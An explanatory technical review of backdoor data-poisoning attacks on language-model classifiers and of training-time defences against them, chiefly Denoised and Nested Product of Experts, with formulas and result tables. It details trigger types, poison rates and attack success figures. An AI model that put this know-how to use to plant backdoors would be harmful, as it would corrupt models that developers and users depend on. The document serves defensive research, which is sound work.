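# Measuring and counteracting the influence of poisoned data during language model training

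## Poisoned training data and how its influence is defined

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone adds or alters training examples to change how the finished model behaves. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to classify or produce it, are vulnerable because developers mostly take training data from the web, users' feedback and public collections instead of writing it themselves. The repository Hugging Face alone hosts more than 100,000 public datasets, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025).

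Some poisoned data makes a model worse at its whole task, which a developer can notice by testing the model on examples kept out of training. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Hidden Killer* that a backdoor is harder to notice. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular feature, the trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants, the target label. A spam filter with a backdoor would stop ordinary spam but pass any message that contained the trigger.

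In the usual threat model, the attacker can change a share of the training examples but has no access to the training process, which the victim runs. Fendley and colleagues call this data poisoning, as opposed to model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training and hands over a finished model. The defender receives the mixed dataset without knowing which examples are poisoned or what the trigger is. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adopts a stricter version, in which the defender also has no clean data to check against.

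### How a poisoned example acts on a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. Given a film review x, a sentiment classifier puts out a probability for each label, here positive or negative. The loss measures how badly that output fits the label y in the training data. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to y:

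$$L(x, y; \theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss is close to zero when the model was confident of the training label, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes a small batch B of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, with η setting the length of the step:

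$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \nabla L(x, y; \theta)$$

Training repeats this update many times. Each example affects the model through its own term in the sum, and the calculation does not check whether y is true.

Most experiments on backdoors in text use SST-2, a collection of about 6,900 training sentences from film reviews. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker poisons, so a rate of 5% means about 345 sentences. For example, an attacker could insert the rare word "cf" into 345 negative sentences and change their labels to positive. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, since researchers have planted backdoors during pretraining with about 250 documents.

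A model might correctly assign a probability of only 0.1% to the positive label for a review that complains of a "lifeless" film. With the honest label, the loss is −ln 0.999, or 0.001, and training on the review barely changes the parameters. With the flipped label, the loss is −ln 0.001, or 6.9. The gradient at the model's output is then about a thousand times as large, and it pushes the output towards positive.

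In a toy classifier that adds up one weight per word, the update raises the weight of every word in the review equally, including "lifeless" and "cf". But "lifeless" also occurs in clean negative reviews, and training on these lowers its weight again. "Cf" occurs only in poisoned reviews, which are all labeled positive, so its weight keeps rising. Once that weight is large enough to determine the answer alone, the loss on the poisoned reviews is small and they barely change the other weights. This is why a model can acquire a backdoor and still classify ordinary reviews well. Real language models combine words in more complicated ways, but the same imbalance affects them.

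Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, chose rare words as triggers because a common word would set off the backdoor in unrelated text, and later training would probably overwrite the association. In one example, triggering the backdoor raised the model's confidence that a scathing sentence was positive from 0.10% to 100%. Their attack tampers with the parameters of a model that the victim then downloads and trains further, so it is stronger than data poisoning alone, though it produces the same behaviour.

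Liu and colleagues describe a backdoor as a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the training label but is irrelevant to the real task. Models learn many shortcuts by accident, but a backdoor is one that an attacker puts in the training data.

The standard attack pairs a visible trigger with a false label, but Fendley and colleagues describe "clean label" attacks, in which a human reader would agree with the label of every poisoned example. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes an attack whose poisoned examples omit the trigger phrase, so a search of the training data for that phrase would not find them. The attack succeeded 49% of the time with fifty poisoned examples in a training set of 67,439, none of the fifty sharing a word with the trigger phrase "James Bond: No Time to Die".

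### Four kinds of trigger

Tests of defences mostly use four types of trigger. The simplest is a rare word, such as "cf", "mn" or "bb", inserted at a random place. Another is a fixed sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie". Both make the text read oddly, so a person or a program that looks for unnatural wording can often spot them.

The grammatical trigger in *Hidden Killer* is a sentence structure, so it adds no out-of-place words. A paraphrasing program rewrites a sentence to open with a subordinate clause, followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The attackers chose this template because it was the rarest in the training data among the twenty that the program handled best.

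Writing style can also act as a backdoor trigger. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, rewrote reviews in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, song lyrics, romantic poetry or tweets. In their illustration, "This is an infuriating film" becomes "How dreadful this movie is". They also strengthened the backdoor by training the model to distinguish rewritten reviews from originals. This required adding a term to the training loss, which an attacker who controls only the data cannot do.

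Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tested all four triggers on SST-2 using only data poisoning. The victim model was BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. The table gives their results for ordinary training on the poisoned data and for training on clean data.

| Trigger | Poison rate | Attack success, poisoned data | Attack success, clean data | Clean accuracy, poisoned data | Clean accuracy, clean data |
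|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 5% | 99.8% | 8.3% | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 5% | 100% | 10.9% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Grammatical form | 20% | 95.6% | 27.2% | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| Writing style | 20% | 86.4% | 17.4% | 91.6% | 91.7% |

The grammatical and stylistic attacks used four times as much poisoned data but succeeded less often. Their triggers are more abstract, and ordinary text contains weak versions of them.

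### Attack success and clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Kurita and colleagues compute it only on inputs whose true label differs from the target label, because if the target label is "positive", a positive review that the model classifies as positive is not evidence of a backdoor.

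A defence should lower attack success without changing clean accuracy. It need not reduce attack success to zero, since even a model trained only on clean data scores above that. A classifier with about 92% accuracy mislabels roughly one review in twelve, including some negative reviews that it labels positive and still labels positive when they contain "cf". This baseline attack success rate differs between experiments. For rare words on SST-2, Kurita and colleagues measured 4.2%, Graf and colleagues 8.3% and Liu and colleagues 11.2%. A defended model's rate is therefore hard to interpret without the clean-trained model's rate from the same experiment.

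Paraphrasing inputs makes even a clean-trained model more likely to give the attacker's target label, and Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*. Some rewritten sentences are so unlike the training data that any model would be likely to misclassify them. By one automatic test, this was true of 21.1% of the reviews rewritten as poetry. In other cases the rewriting changed the sentiment, so the target label was correct. Shen and colleagues propose subtracting the clean-trained model's attack success rate from the poisoned model's. For BERT on SST-2, the difference is 91 percentage points for the rare-word trigger and 73 for the grammatical trigger.

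The difference is much smaller for style. With Bible style, the clean-trained model already scored 80% and the poisoned one 95%, which is 15 points higher. Graf and colleagues' figures for a stylistic trigger give a difference of 69 points. The choice of style can hardly explain this discrepancy, because Shen and colleagues found that clean-trained models scored at least 79% with each of the four styles they tried on SST-2. Differences in how the test reviews were rewritten and selected might explain it. If the higher clean-trained scores are right, the style attack mostly confuses classifiers whether or not anyone has poisoned them, and a defence that works on training could do little about it.

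### Influence: training with and without an example

The influence of a training example is the difference that including it makes to a chosen behaviour of the trained model. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, write this as a difference between two probabilities. Let S be the training set, S∖i the same set without example i, and A the training algorithm, which yields a somewhat different model h on every run because it starts from random parameters. The influence of example i on the answer y to an input x is then

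$$\mathrm{infl}(i; x, y) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x) = y] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[h(x) = y]$$

If 90% of the models trained with the example answer y, and 60% of those trained without it do, the influence is 0.3. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies the same comparison to models that produce text, using any measure of performance instead of the probability of a correct label.

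To study a backdoor, we can take x to be a negative review containing the trigger "cf" and y to be the label "positive". *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) notes that y need not be the true label, so the definition works equally well for this false one. A large positive influence means that the training example helps the attack.

Measuring influence directly takes a lot of computation. Feldman and Zhang estimate that the number of training runs grows with the number of examples divided by the square of the acceptable error. For 6,900 reviews and a standard error of 0.1, that is roughly 690,000 runs. Researchers therefore rely on influence scores, which estimate influence without retraining.

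An example also has an influence on itself. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A model classifies the picture as a chair only if the picture was in its training data, so the picture's influence on itself is large. A mislabelled example like this may do no harm on other inputs. Poison matters because of its influence on other inputs, specifically those where the attacker will later place the trigger.

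The influence of a group of poisoned examples can be very different from the influence of any one of them. If any one of the 345 reviews is removed, the model still learns from the other 344 that "cf" means positive, so attack success hardly changes and the formula gives each review an influence near zero. But when Graf and colleagues trained on the clean originals instead, attack success fell from 99.8% to 8.3%. They restored the reviews rather than deleting them, so this drop only approximates the group's influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. A defender who tests examples one at a time could therefore conclude that every poisoned review in the set is harmless.

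The chosen behaviour matters just as much. Influence on the average loss over ordinary test inputs shows whether an example makes the model better or worse in general, and good poison is nearly harmless by that standard. In Graf and colleagues' test, the rare-word attack lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points and the fixed-sentence attack did not lower it at all. In the James Bond experiments, the drop was at most 0.1 points. The damage shows up only in answers to inputs with the trigger, which the defender does not know, and this causes much of the difficulty of using influence for defence.

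### Before, during and after training

A defender can act before, during or after training. Filtering removes suspicious examples from the dataset before training. Repair after training tries to erase any backdoor the model may contain. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) does this by removing parts of the network. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) uses further training, and still tests its method on rare words, fixed phrases and the grammatical template from *Hidden Killer*. A training-time defence changes the training data, the loss or the procedure so that training on poisoned data produces a sound model.

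The boundaries between stages of defence are loose. Graf and colleagues count discarding examples as a training-time defence, and *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) combines two stages by giving the model a side branch that absorbs the backdoor during training and pruning the branch afterwards.

Researchers defend against poisoned data during training in four main ways. Liu and colleagues, and later Graf and colleagues, train a small model alongside the main one to absorb the backdoor, then discard the small model. Other researchers give each example an influence score and remove or counteract those that appear harmful. A third approach limits how far any example, poisoned or clean, can move the parameters. The fourth keeps the poisoned data but changes what the model learns from it, for instance with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that asks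 for the unwanted behaviour during training and is absent when people use the model. Researchers disagree about whether a defender must find the poison to stop it. Scoring helps only if poisoned examples stand out from the rest, while Graf and colleagues aim to protect the main model without detecting any.

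## Letting a weaker model absorb the backdoor: Denoised Product of Experts

In Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE), Liu and colleagues defend a text classifier by training a small, disposable model beside it, which they call the trigger-only model. A small model picks up a shortcut more easily than it learns a whole task, so they expect it to learn the link between the trigger and the target label. The classifier then learns from what the small model leaves unexplained.

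### Origins in work on dataset bias

The idea comes from research on shortcuts that enter datasets by accident. Much of this research uses natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the usual datasets, words such as "not" occur mostly in contradictions, so a model can score well by looking for them. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) gives the example that such a model may decide "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats". To counter this, He, Zha and Wang trained one model only on features known to mislead, then trained a second to concentrate on the examples the first predicts badly. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) applied a similar two-stage method to questions about images and to reading comprehension.

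These methods require someone to know the shortcut beforehand, but a defender does not know the trigger. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) removed this requirement by relying only on the weak model's limited capacity. The weak model was a 4-million-parameter version of BERT, trained on the same data as the 110-million-parameter main model. In 43% of 1,000 training examples that the weak model answered confidently but wrongly, it predicted a contradiction and the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, and the two shared many words. Researchers had already identified both shortcuts by hand.

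Two other papers have designs similar to DPoE's. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, trained the weak and strong models at the same time. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021) attached the weak classifier to the main model's intermediate layers.

### How the combined prediction shields the main model

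BERT and most other language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. In DPoE the trigger-only model consists of part of this stack, such as the first few layers. For a given training example, let p be the main model's probabilities for the labels and b the trigger-only model's. DPoE combines them into

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \beta \log b)$$

Softmax exponentiates a list of numbers and rescales the results to sum to one, so the formula is a product of experts:

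$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j^{\beta}}$$

The coefficient β sets the weight of the trigger-only model. Training minimizes the loss −log p̂<sub>y</sub>, where y is the training label, and updates the parameters of both models together. After training, only the main model makes predictions.

To see how this protects the main model, we can look at the raw scores m<sub>k</sub> that it assigns to the labels before its own softmax. Each log p<sub>k</sub> equals m<sub>k</sub> minus a number that is the same for all labels, and softmax ignores such a number. The loss is therefore

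$$L = -(m_y + \beta \log b_y) + \log \sum_j \exp(m_j + \beta \log b_j)$$

and its slope with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_k} = \hat{p}_k - \delta_{yk}$$

where δ<sub>yk</sub> is 1 for the training label and 0 for the others. Ordinary training has the same slope with p<sub>k</sub> in place of p̂<sub>k</sub>. The example reaches the main model's parameters only through these slopes. If the combined prediction already gives the training label a probability near one, all the slopes are near zero and the example hardly changes the main model. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, gave this justification for dataset bias, and Liu and colleagues adopted it. Their appendix omits the minus sign in front of the gradient, but this does not affect the argument.

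With two labels, the error term 1 − p̂<sub>y</sub> is the strength of the push towards the training label. The table shows this term for β = 1 and a main model that still assigns p = 0.5 to each label. Under ordinary training, it would be 0.5 in all three rows.

| Trigger-only model's probability for the training label | Combined probability | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
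| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A poisoned review whose trigger the small model has learned falls in the first row, where the push on the main model is one-fiftieth as strong as usual. If the small model finds no useful cue in a review, as in the second row, the main model learns from it as it would without the defence. If the small model favours the wrong label, the main model gets a stronger push than usual.

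The same arithmetic applies to clean examples. The main model learns less from a review that calls a film "wonderful", which a shallow model can classify easily, than from a sarcastic review that may mislead the shallow model. This shift from easy to hard examples can reduce ordinary accuracy. Sanh and colleagues measured a drop from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI, a standard collection of about 433,000 sentence pairs for inference. They recovered much of that accuracy by adding the main model's ordinary loss to the combined loss.

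The undecided main model is a favourable case for the defence. Suppose instead that the main model correctly classifies a poisoned review as negative and gives the target label a probability of only 0.01, while the trigger-only model gives it 0.99. With β = 1 the two cancel, the combined probability is 0.5, and an error term of 0.5 still pushes the main model towards the false label. With β = 2 the combined probability is 0.99 and the push almost disappears. A larger β thus protects a main model that already classifies the text correctly. Liu and colleagues tried several values of β on one dataset, and the results changed only slightly.

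The loss alone does not determine which model learns the trigger. The small, trigger-only model's scores receive the same slopes as the main model's, multiplied by β, so with β = 1 we could swap the two models without changing the loss. Whether the small model learns the trigger and the main model learns the task depends on the small model learning the trigger sooner, for which researchers have some evidence, and on its being too weak to learn the task well. Earlier methods trained the weak model more directly. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained it on its own loss, and Clark and colleagues in 2020 added such a loss with a weight of 0.2.

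The weak model can learn too much, or the main model can learn the backdoor. When Clark and colleagues gave both models the same capacity, results were often worse than with no correction, and the model meant to be weak seemed to have learned complex patterns. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* describes the second problem in image classifiers. If the weak branch does not predict the target label for a poisoned image, the loss pushes the main branch to predict it, and the main branch's greater capacity may let it learn the backdoor instead. This is more likely with complex triggers. The same paper argues that text classifiers are an easier case, because developers usually start from a clean pretrained model. In a plot of one attack on images, poisoned examples formed a separate cluster in a pretrained network but mixed with clean ones in a network trained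 from scratch.

### Four ways to handle false labels

In research on dataset bias, the training labels are mostly true, so what the main model still learns from biased examples does little harm, but the usual backdoor attack flips labels, so anything the main model learns from poisoned examples is wrong. An error term of 0.01 is small, but hundreds of poisoned examples recur in every pass through the data, and the trigger-only model is not yet confident early in training. Liu and colleagues therefore add a technique for learning from unreliable labels, which the word "denoised" refers to, and compare four such techniques.

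R-Drop makes use of dropout, a common procedure that switches off random parts of a network during training. It passes each example through the main model twice, with different parts switched off, and penalises disagreement between the two predictions p<sup>(1)</sup> and p<sup>(2)</sup>:

$$L = -\log \hat{p}_y + \alpha\left[\mathrm{KL}(p^{(1)} \| p^{(2)}) + \mathrm{KL}(p^{(2)} \| p^{(1)})\right]$$

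Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ, and α is the weight of the penalty. If a network has memorised a false label from a few incidental details, its predictions would presumably be unstable when some of its parts are removed, so the penalty discourages memorisation.

Label smoothing treats each training label as slightly uncertain. With two possible labels and a smoothing of 0.1, the training label counts as 95% likely and the other as 5%. The loss is then lowest when the model is 95% confident in the training label, which may be false, and rises if the model becomes more confident.

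Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second loss that swaps the model's prediction and the label. The formula for this reverse loss contains the logarithm of zero, which implementations replace with a fixed negative number such as −4. With −4, the added loss is 4(1 − p<sub>y</sub>), where p<sub>y</sub> is the probability the model gives the label, and the size of its slope with respect to the label's score is 4p<sub>y</sub>(1 − p<sub>y</sub>). This slope is largest on examples the model is unsure about. If the model gives a false label a probability of 0.001, the slope is only about 0.004.

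Re-weighting reduces the weight of every example that the trigger-only model predicts with high confidence. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had used the weight (1 − b<sub>y</sub>)<sup>2</sup> as an alternative to the product of experts. When the confidence b<sub>y</sub> is 0.99, this weight multiplies the example's loss by 0.0001. Clean examples that are easy to predict lose weight along with the poisoned ones.

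### Choosing settings without clean data

A defender has to choose the depth of the trigger-only model, the strength of the denoising, and β. Developers normally choose such settings by testing options on held-out data, but Liu and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean data and no examples of the trigger. Instead, they build a substitute validation set from the poisoned training data after a training run. They treat an example as suspected-poisoned if the trigger-only model gives its training label a very high probability, for instance 1.0, and the main model gives it a very low one, for instance below 0.2. They treat examples with the reverse pattern as suspected-clean. With good settings, the main model should rarely predict the training label for suspected-poisoned examples and usually predict it for suspected-clean ones.

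An appendix defends this procedure with two equations. Suppose a share α<sub>P</sub> of the suspected-poisoned part is truly poisoned. If acc is the main model's clean accuracy and asr its attack success rate, the share of this part on which it predicts the training label should be

$$\mathrm{asr}_P = (1 - \alpha_P)\,\mathrm{acc} + \alpha_P\,\mathrm{asr}$$

When α<sub>P</sub> is close to one, asr<sub>P</sub> is close to the real attack success rate. The second equation is the equivalent for the suspected-clean part, where the share of poisoned examples should be close to zero, so the measured accuracy should be close to acc.

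The equations assume that the clean examples in each part are typical clean examples, but the main model's own confidence helped select them. If the main model gives the training label a probability below 0.2, it must predict some other label, whether there are two labels or four, since the highest of four probabilities is at least 0.25. The main model will therefore score zero, the best possible result, on the suspected-poisoned part it helped select, whatever it has learned.

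This could let a failed defence pass. If the main model has absorbed the backdoor, it gives poisoned examples high confidence, so none of them enters the suspected-poisoned part, which fills up with difficult clean reviews that the trigger-only model happens to get right. The score is again zero. A defender could avoid the circularity by building the set from one training run and using it to judge the others, but the set would then be only as good as the trigger-only model in that run. It is unclear from the description of DPoE which approach Liu and colleagues used.

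Graf and colleagues, who adopted the procedure, point out that if the trigger-only model has learned only one of several triggers, the suspected-poisoned part will contain only that trigger and the defence will look better than it is. They therefore also compare how much of the training data each setting flags, since an unusually low share suggests that the trigger-only model has missed a trigger. To measure ordinary accuracy, they assume that the defender has a small clean dataset after all.

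### Results with BERT

Liu and colleagues tested DPoE on three classification tasks with BERT as the main model. Besides SST-2, they used OffensEval, a set of over 14,000 English tweets labeled as offensive or not, and AG News, a set of news items labeled with one of four topics. They poisoned 5% of the training data for the rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers and 20% for the grammatical one. They also tested a mixed attack that poisoned 20% of the data in total, with one of the three triggers in each poisoned example.

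They compared DPoE with four defences that look for signs of a trigger. ONION uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how surprising a text is, then deletes words that make it much more surprising. BKI scores how much each word matters to the classifier's predictions, infers which words are likely triggers and discards the training examples they have contaminated. STRIP alters an input several times and treats it as poisoned if the prediction stays the same, because a trigger should override the rest of the text. RAP makes one fixed alteration and measures how much the probability of a chosen label changes, which should be more for clean inputs than for poisoned ones. In the survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024) judge that tests that alter the input, as STRIP and RAP do, generally detect poison better than measures of surprise but require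 more computation.

The table gives the results for SST-2. The first four numeric columns are attack success rates, and the last is the range of clean accuracy across the four attacks.

| Training or defence | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Grammatical | Mixed | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.8% | 99.8% | 95.8% | 96.8% | 89.6–91.3% |
| Clean data | 11.2% | 21.9% | 25.2% | 20.6% | 91.2% |
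| ONION | 18.8% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 69.5% | 84.6–88.3% |
| BKI | 13.9% | 99.9% | 94.4% | 61.2% | 86.4–91.7% |
| STRIP | 18.8% | 97.5% | 95.9% | 62.2% | 84.9–91.2% |
| RAP | 19.1% | 78.2% | 50.5% | 49.6% | 85.3–89.2% |
| Plain product of experts | 10.0% | 18.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% | 89.5–90.8% |
| DPoE, R-Drop | 6.1% | 12.6% | 23.0% | 12.7% | 88.9–91.5% |
| DPoE, label smoothing | 10.0% | 23.9% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 90.1–90.8% |
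| DPoE, re-weighting | 7.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 20.0% | 89.3–91.6% |
| DPoE, symmetric cross-entropy | 10.1% | 25.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 89.1–91.3% |

The four earlier defences all worked fairly well against rare-word triggers. ONION and BKI examine one word at a time, so they were unlikely to find a grammatical trigger. RAP did better than the others on the remaining attacks, but at least half of the grammatical attacks still succeeded against it.

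Most of the improvement comes from the product of experts itself. Without any denoising, it reduced the success rates of the word and sentence attacks to slightly below the rate for clean training, and that of the grammatical attack to within four points of it. Denoising helped most against the mixed attack, where R-Drop reduced the success rate from 28.4% to 12.7%. No technique was best against every attack. Symmetric cross-entropy did slightly worse than plain product of experts against each single trigger but slightly better against the mixed attack. A defender who does not know the trigger would have to choose among the four without knowing which works best against it.

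Liu and colleagues also say that denoising greatly improves clean accuracy. This is clearest on AG News under the word attack, where accuracy was 89.8% with plain product of experts and 94.9% with R-Drop. On SST-2 the gains are mostly below one point, and under the grammatical attack three of the four techniques gave slightly lower accuracy than no denoising.

On OffensEval, DPoE with R-Drop kept the success rate of every attack between 5% and 8%, within about one point of the rate after clean training. On AG News, the word and sentence attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the grammatical attack succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 5.2% after clean training, and the mixed attack succeeded 10.1% of the time, compared with 2.1%. Raising the poison rate in the grammatical attack on OffensEval had little effect on DPoE, but it reduced the clean accuracy of ONION and RAP.

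Liu and colleagues also checked whether the trigger-only model had absorbed the backdoor, as they intended. Without a defence, BERT gave most poisoned OffensEval examples the target label with almost complete confidence. With DPoE, the trigger-only model did this instead, and the main model had low confidence in that label. This is good evidence for the mechanism in one setting. How reliably it works elsewhere is uncertain, because the paper reports only one figure for each combination, with no variation between runs, and a re-implementation gave a very different result. Graf and colleagues, using DPoE with R-Drop, measured 90.6% for the grammatical attack on SST-2, compared with the original 23.0%.

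### Llama 2 and the attacks that never succeeded

Liu and colleagues also applied DPoE with R-Drop to Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta with about sixty times as many parameters as BERT. They used the model as a classifier on two of the three tasks and compared the results only with ONION's.

| Task and trigger | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ONION | Attack success, DPoE | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, DPoE |
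|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 93.8% | 27.0% | 7.3% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| SST-2, fixed sentence | 99.9% | 98.9% | 15.3% | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| SST-2, grammatical | 95.2% | 94.8% | 19.5% | 95.9% | 93.7% |
| SST-2, mixed | 91.9% | 87.6% | 16.3% | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| OffensEval, rare word | 96.8% | 21.5% | 8.9% | 84.1% | 83.0% |
| OffensEval, fixed sentence | 99.8% | 96.7% | 0.00% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
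| OffensEval, grammatical | 98.7% | 95.5% | 0.00% | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| OffensEval, mixed | 93.6% | 77.4% | 6.3% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The two zeros are suspiciously good, because ordinary mistakes normally keep even a clean-trained model's rate above zero. BERT trained on clean OffensEval data gave the target label to 6.1% of the test tweets with the fixed sentence and 5.3% of those with the grammatical form. Liu and colleagues did not train Llama 2 on clean data for comparison, but its accuracy on this task was about the same as BERT's, so there is no obvious reason for it to have made no such mistakes.

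With BERT on AG News, DPoE with label smoothing reduced the grammatical attack's success rate to 0.05%, against 5.2% for clean training, while clean accuracy dropped from 94.5% to 90.1%. Liu and colleagues take rates below those of clean training as a sign that DPoE also protects against misleading cues that the trigger brings into the text. But the main model may instead have learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target label, or to predict that label less often in general. On OffensEval, clean accuracy fell by only about three points, so the model cannot have stopped predicting the label altogether there.

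Research on dataset bias gives reason to expect such overcorrection. Clark and colleagues showed in 2019 that multiplying the two models' predictions is strictly justified only if the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. A backdoor with flipped labels violates this condition because, among reviews labeled positive, the ones with the trigger read as negative. Clark and colleagues created a milder violation on purpose. They put a token at the start of each text that usually indicated the correct label, and another token that showed when the first was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel the biased model's answer in the unreliable cases. At test time it gave the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the token would have given it 33%. A version that learned how much weight to give the biased model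 for each input gave 34.5%, but DPoE uses the same β for every input.

Clean text could produce the same effect for the grammatical trigger, because some ordinary sentences open with a subordinate clause and carry a label other than the target. If the trigger-only model confidently gives such a sentence the target label, the error term for the true label approaches one, and training pushes the main model strongly away from the target label on sentences of this kind. The fixed sentence is unlikely to occur in clean tweets, so this cannot explain the zero for that trigger.

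The size of the weak model may also matter. When Sanh and colleagues increased theirs to 41 million parameters, the main model learned to do the opposite of the word-overlap shortcut. It scored 97% on test pairs that contradicted the shortcut, 3% on pairs that fitted it, and 28% on ordinary MNLI. Each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers has about 200 million parameters, so even a one-layer trigger-only model is larger than BERT.

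It would help settle the matter to test the main model by adding the trigger to inputs for which the target label is correct, which attack success rates normally leave out. If the trigger stops the model from giving that label, the attacker has kept some control, even if the trigger no longer causes wrong answers on other inputs.

The main model may have learned the trigger even if the attack success rate is low. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained simple classifiers to detect shortcuts from the internal activity of natural language inference models. The classifiers were 88.8% accurate at detecting whether two sentences shared their words when applied to an ordinary model, and 91.7% accurate when applied to one trained with a product of experts. In general, the better a model resisted a shortcut, the more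 easily the classifiers could detect it. The study did not cover backdoors, but if the same holds for them, a main model could represent a trigger without acting on it, and further training on poisoned data might quickly restore the backdoor.

### Unpoisoned data and stated limits

A defender often does not know whether a dataset contains poison, so a defence should do no harm when there is none. Liu and colleagues trained BERT with DPoE on the clean versions of all three datasets. Clean accuracy was between 0.3 points lower and 1.6 points higher than with ordinary training, depending on the dataset and the denoising technique. They suggest that when there is no backdoor, the trigger-only model absorbs natural shortcuts, and that this helps the main model.

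Denoising may instead help on a dataset whose original labels contain mistakes, with or without a trigger-only model, and this explanation fits the figures better. Plain product of experts raised accuracy by 0.1 points on SST-2 and lowered it by 0.2 points on each of the other two datasets, while the largest gains, on OffensEval, came with R-Drop and symmetric cross-entropy. The comparison model had no denoising, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of denoising from that of the trigger-only model. The same caution applies where DPoE trained on poisoned data was more accurate than ordinary training on clean data.

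Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested DPoE only on English-language classifiers, with few tasks, triggers and base models. They expect that it would need substantial changes to work for models that generate text. DPoE also requires control over training, so it cannot help a user who receives a finished model.

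## Defending against several triggers at once: Nested Product of Experts

DPoE relies on one small model to learn every backdoor in the training data. Graf and colleagues argue that one may not be enough when a dataset contains several kinds of trigger. The word "cf" is a single token, which a few transformer layers can recognise, but a biblical style is a pattern across a whole sentence. A small model trained on both may learn the word and miss the style, so that the main model learns the stylistic backdoor.

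Datasets taken from the web could easily contain poisoned examples from several independent attackers. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that several backdoors can be planted in one image classifier with little loss of clean accuracy, and that existing defences do not stop them effectively. For text, Graf and colleagues propose Nested Product of Experts (NPoE), which replaces DPoE's single trigger-only model with several.

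### Several small models and a gate

For a given input, let p be the main model's probabilities for the labels, as before, and b<sup>1</sup>, …, b<sup>k</sup> those of the k trigger-only models. A further small network, the gate, reads the input and gives each trigger-only model a weight g<sup>j</sup>, and the weights sum to one. NPoE combines all the predictions in two steps:

$$q = \sum_{j=1}^{k} g^j \log b^j, \qquad \hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \beta q)$$

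Graf and colleagues call the group of small models a mixture of experts, the usual name for several models with a learned gate. A true mixture would average the probabilities themselves. This formula averages their logarithms, so the "mixture" is itself a weighted product:

$$\hat{p}_y \propto p_y \prod_{j=1}^{k} (b^j_y)^{\beta g^j}$$

DPoE is the case with k = 1. The exponents add up to β for any number of small models, so adding models strengthens the protection only if the gate gives more weight to the one that has learned the trigger.

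Suppose there are two labels, β is 1, and the main model gives each label a probability of 0.5. One trigger-only model recognises the trigger and gives the false target label a probability of 0.99, while the other trigger-only models give it 0.5. The table shows the error term, which measures the push towards the false label. In ordinary training, it would be 0.5.

| Gate's weight on the model that recognises the trigger | Error term, weighted product | Error term, true mixture |
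|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

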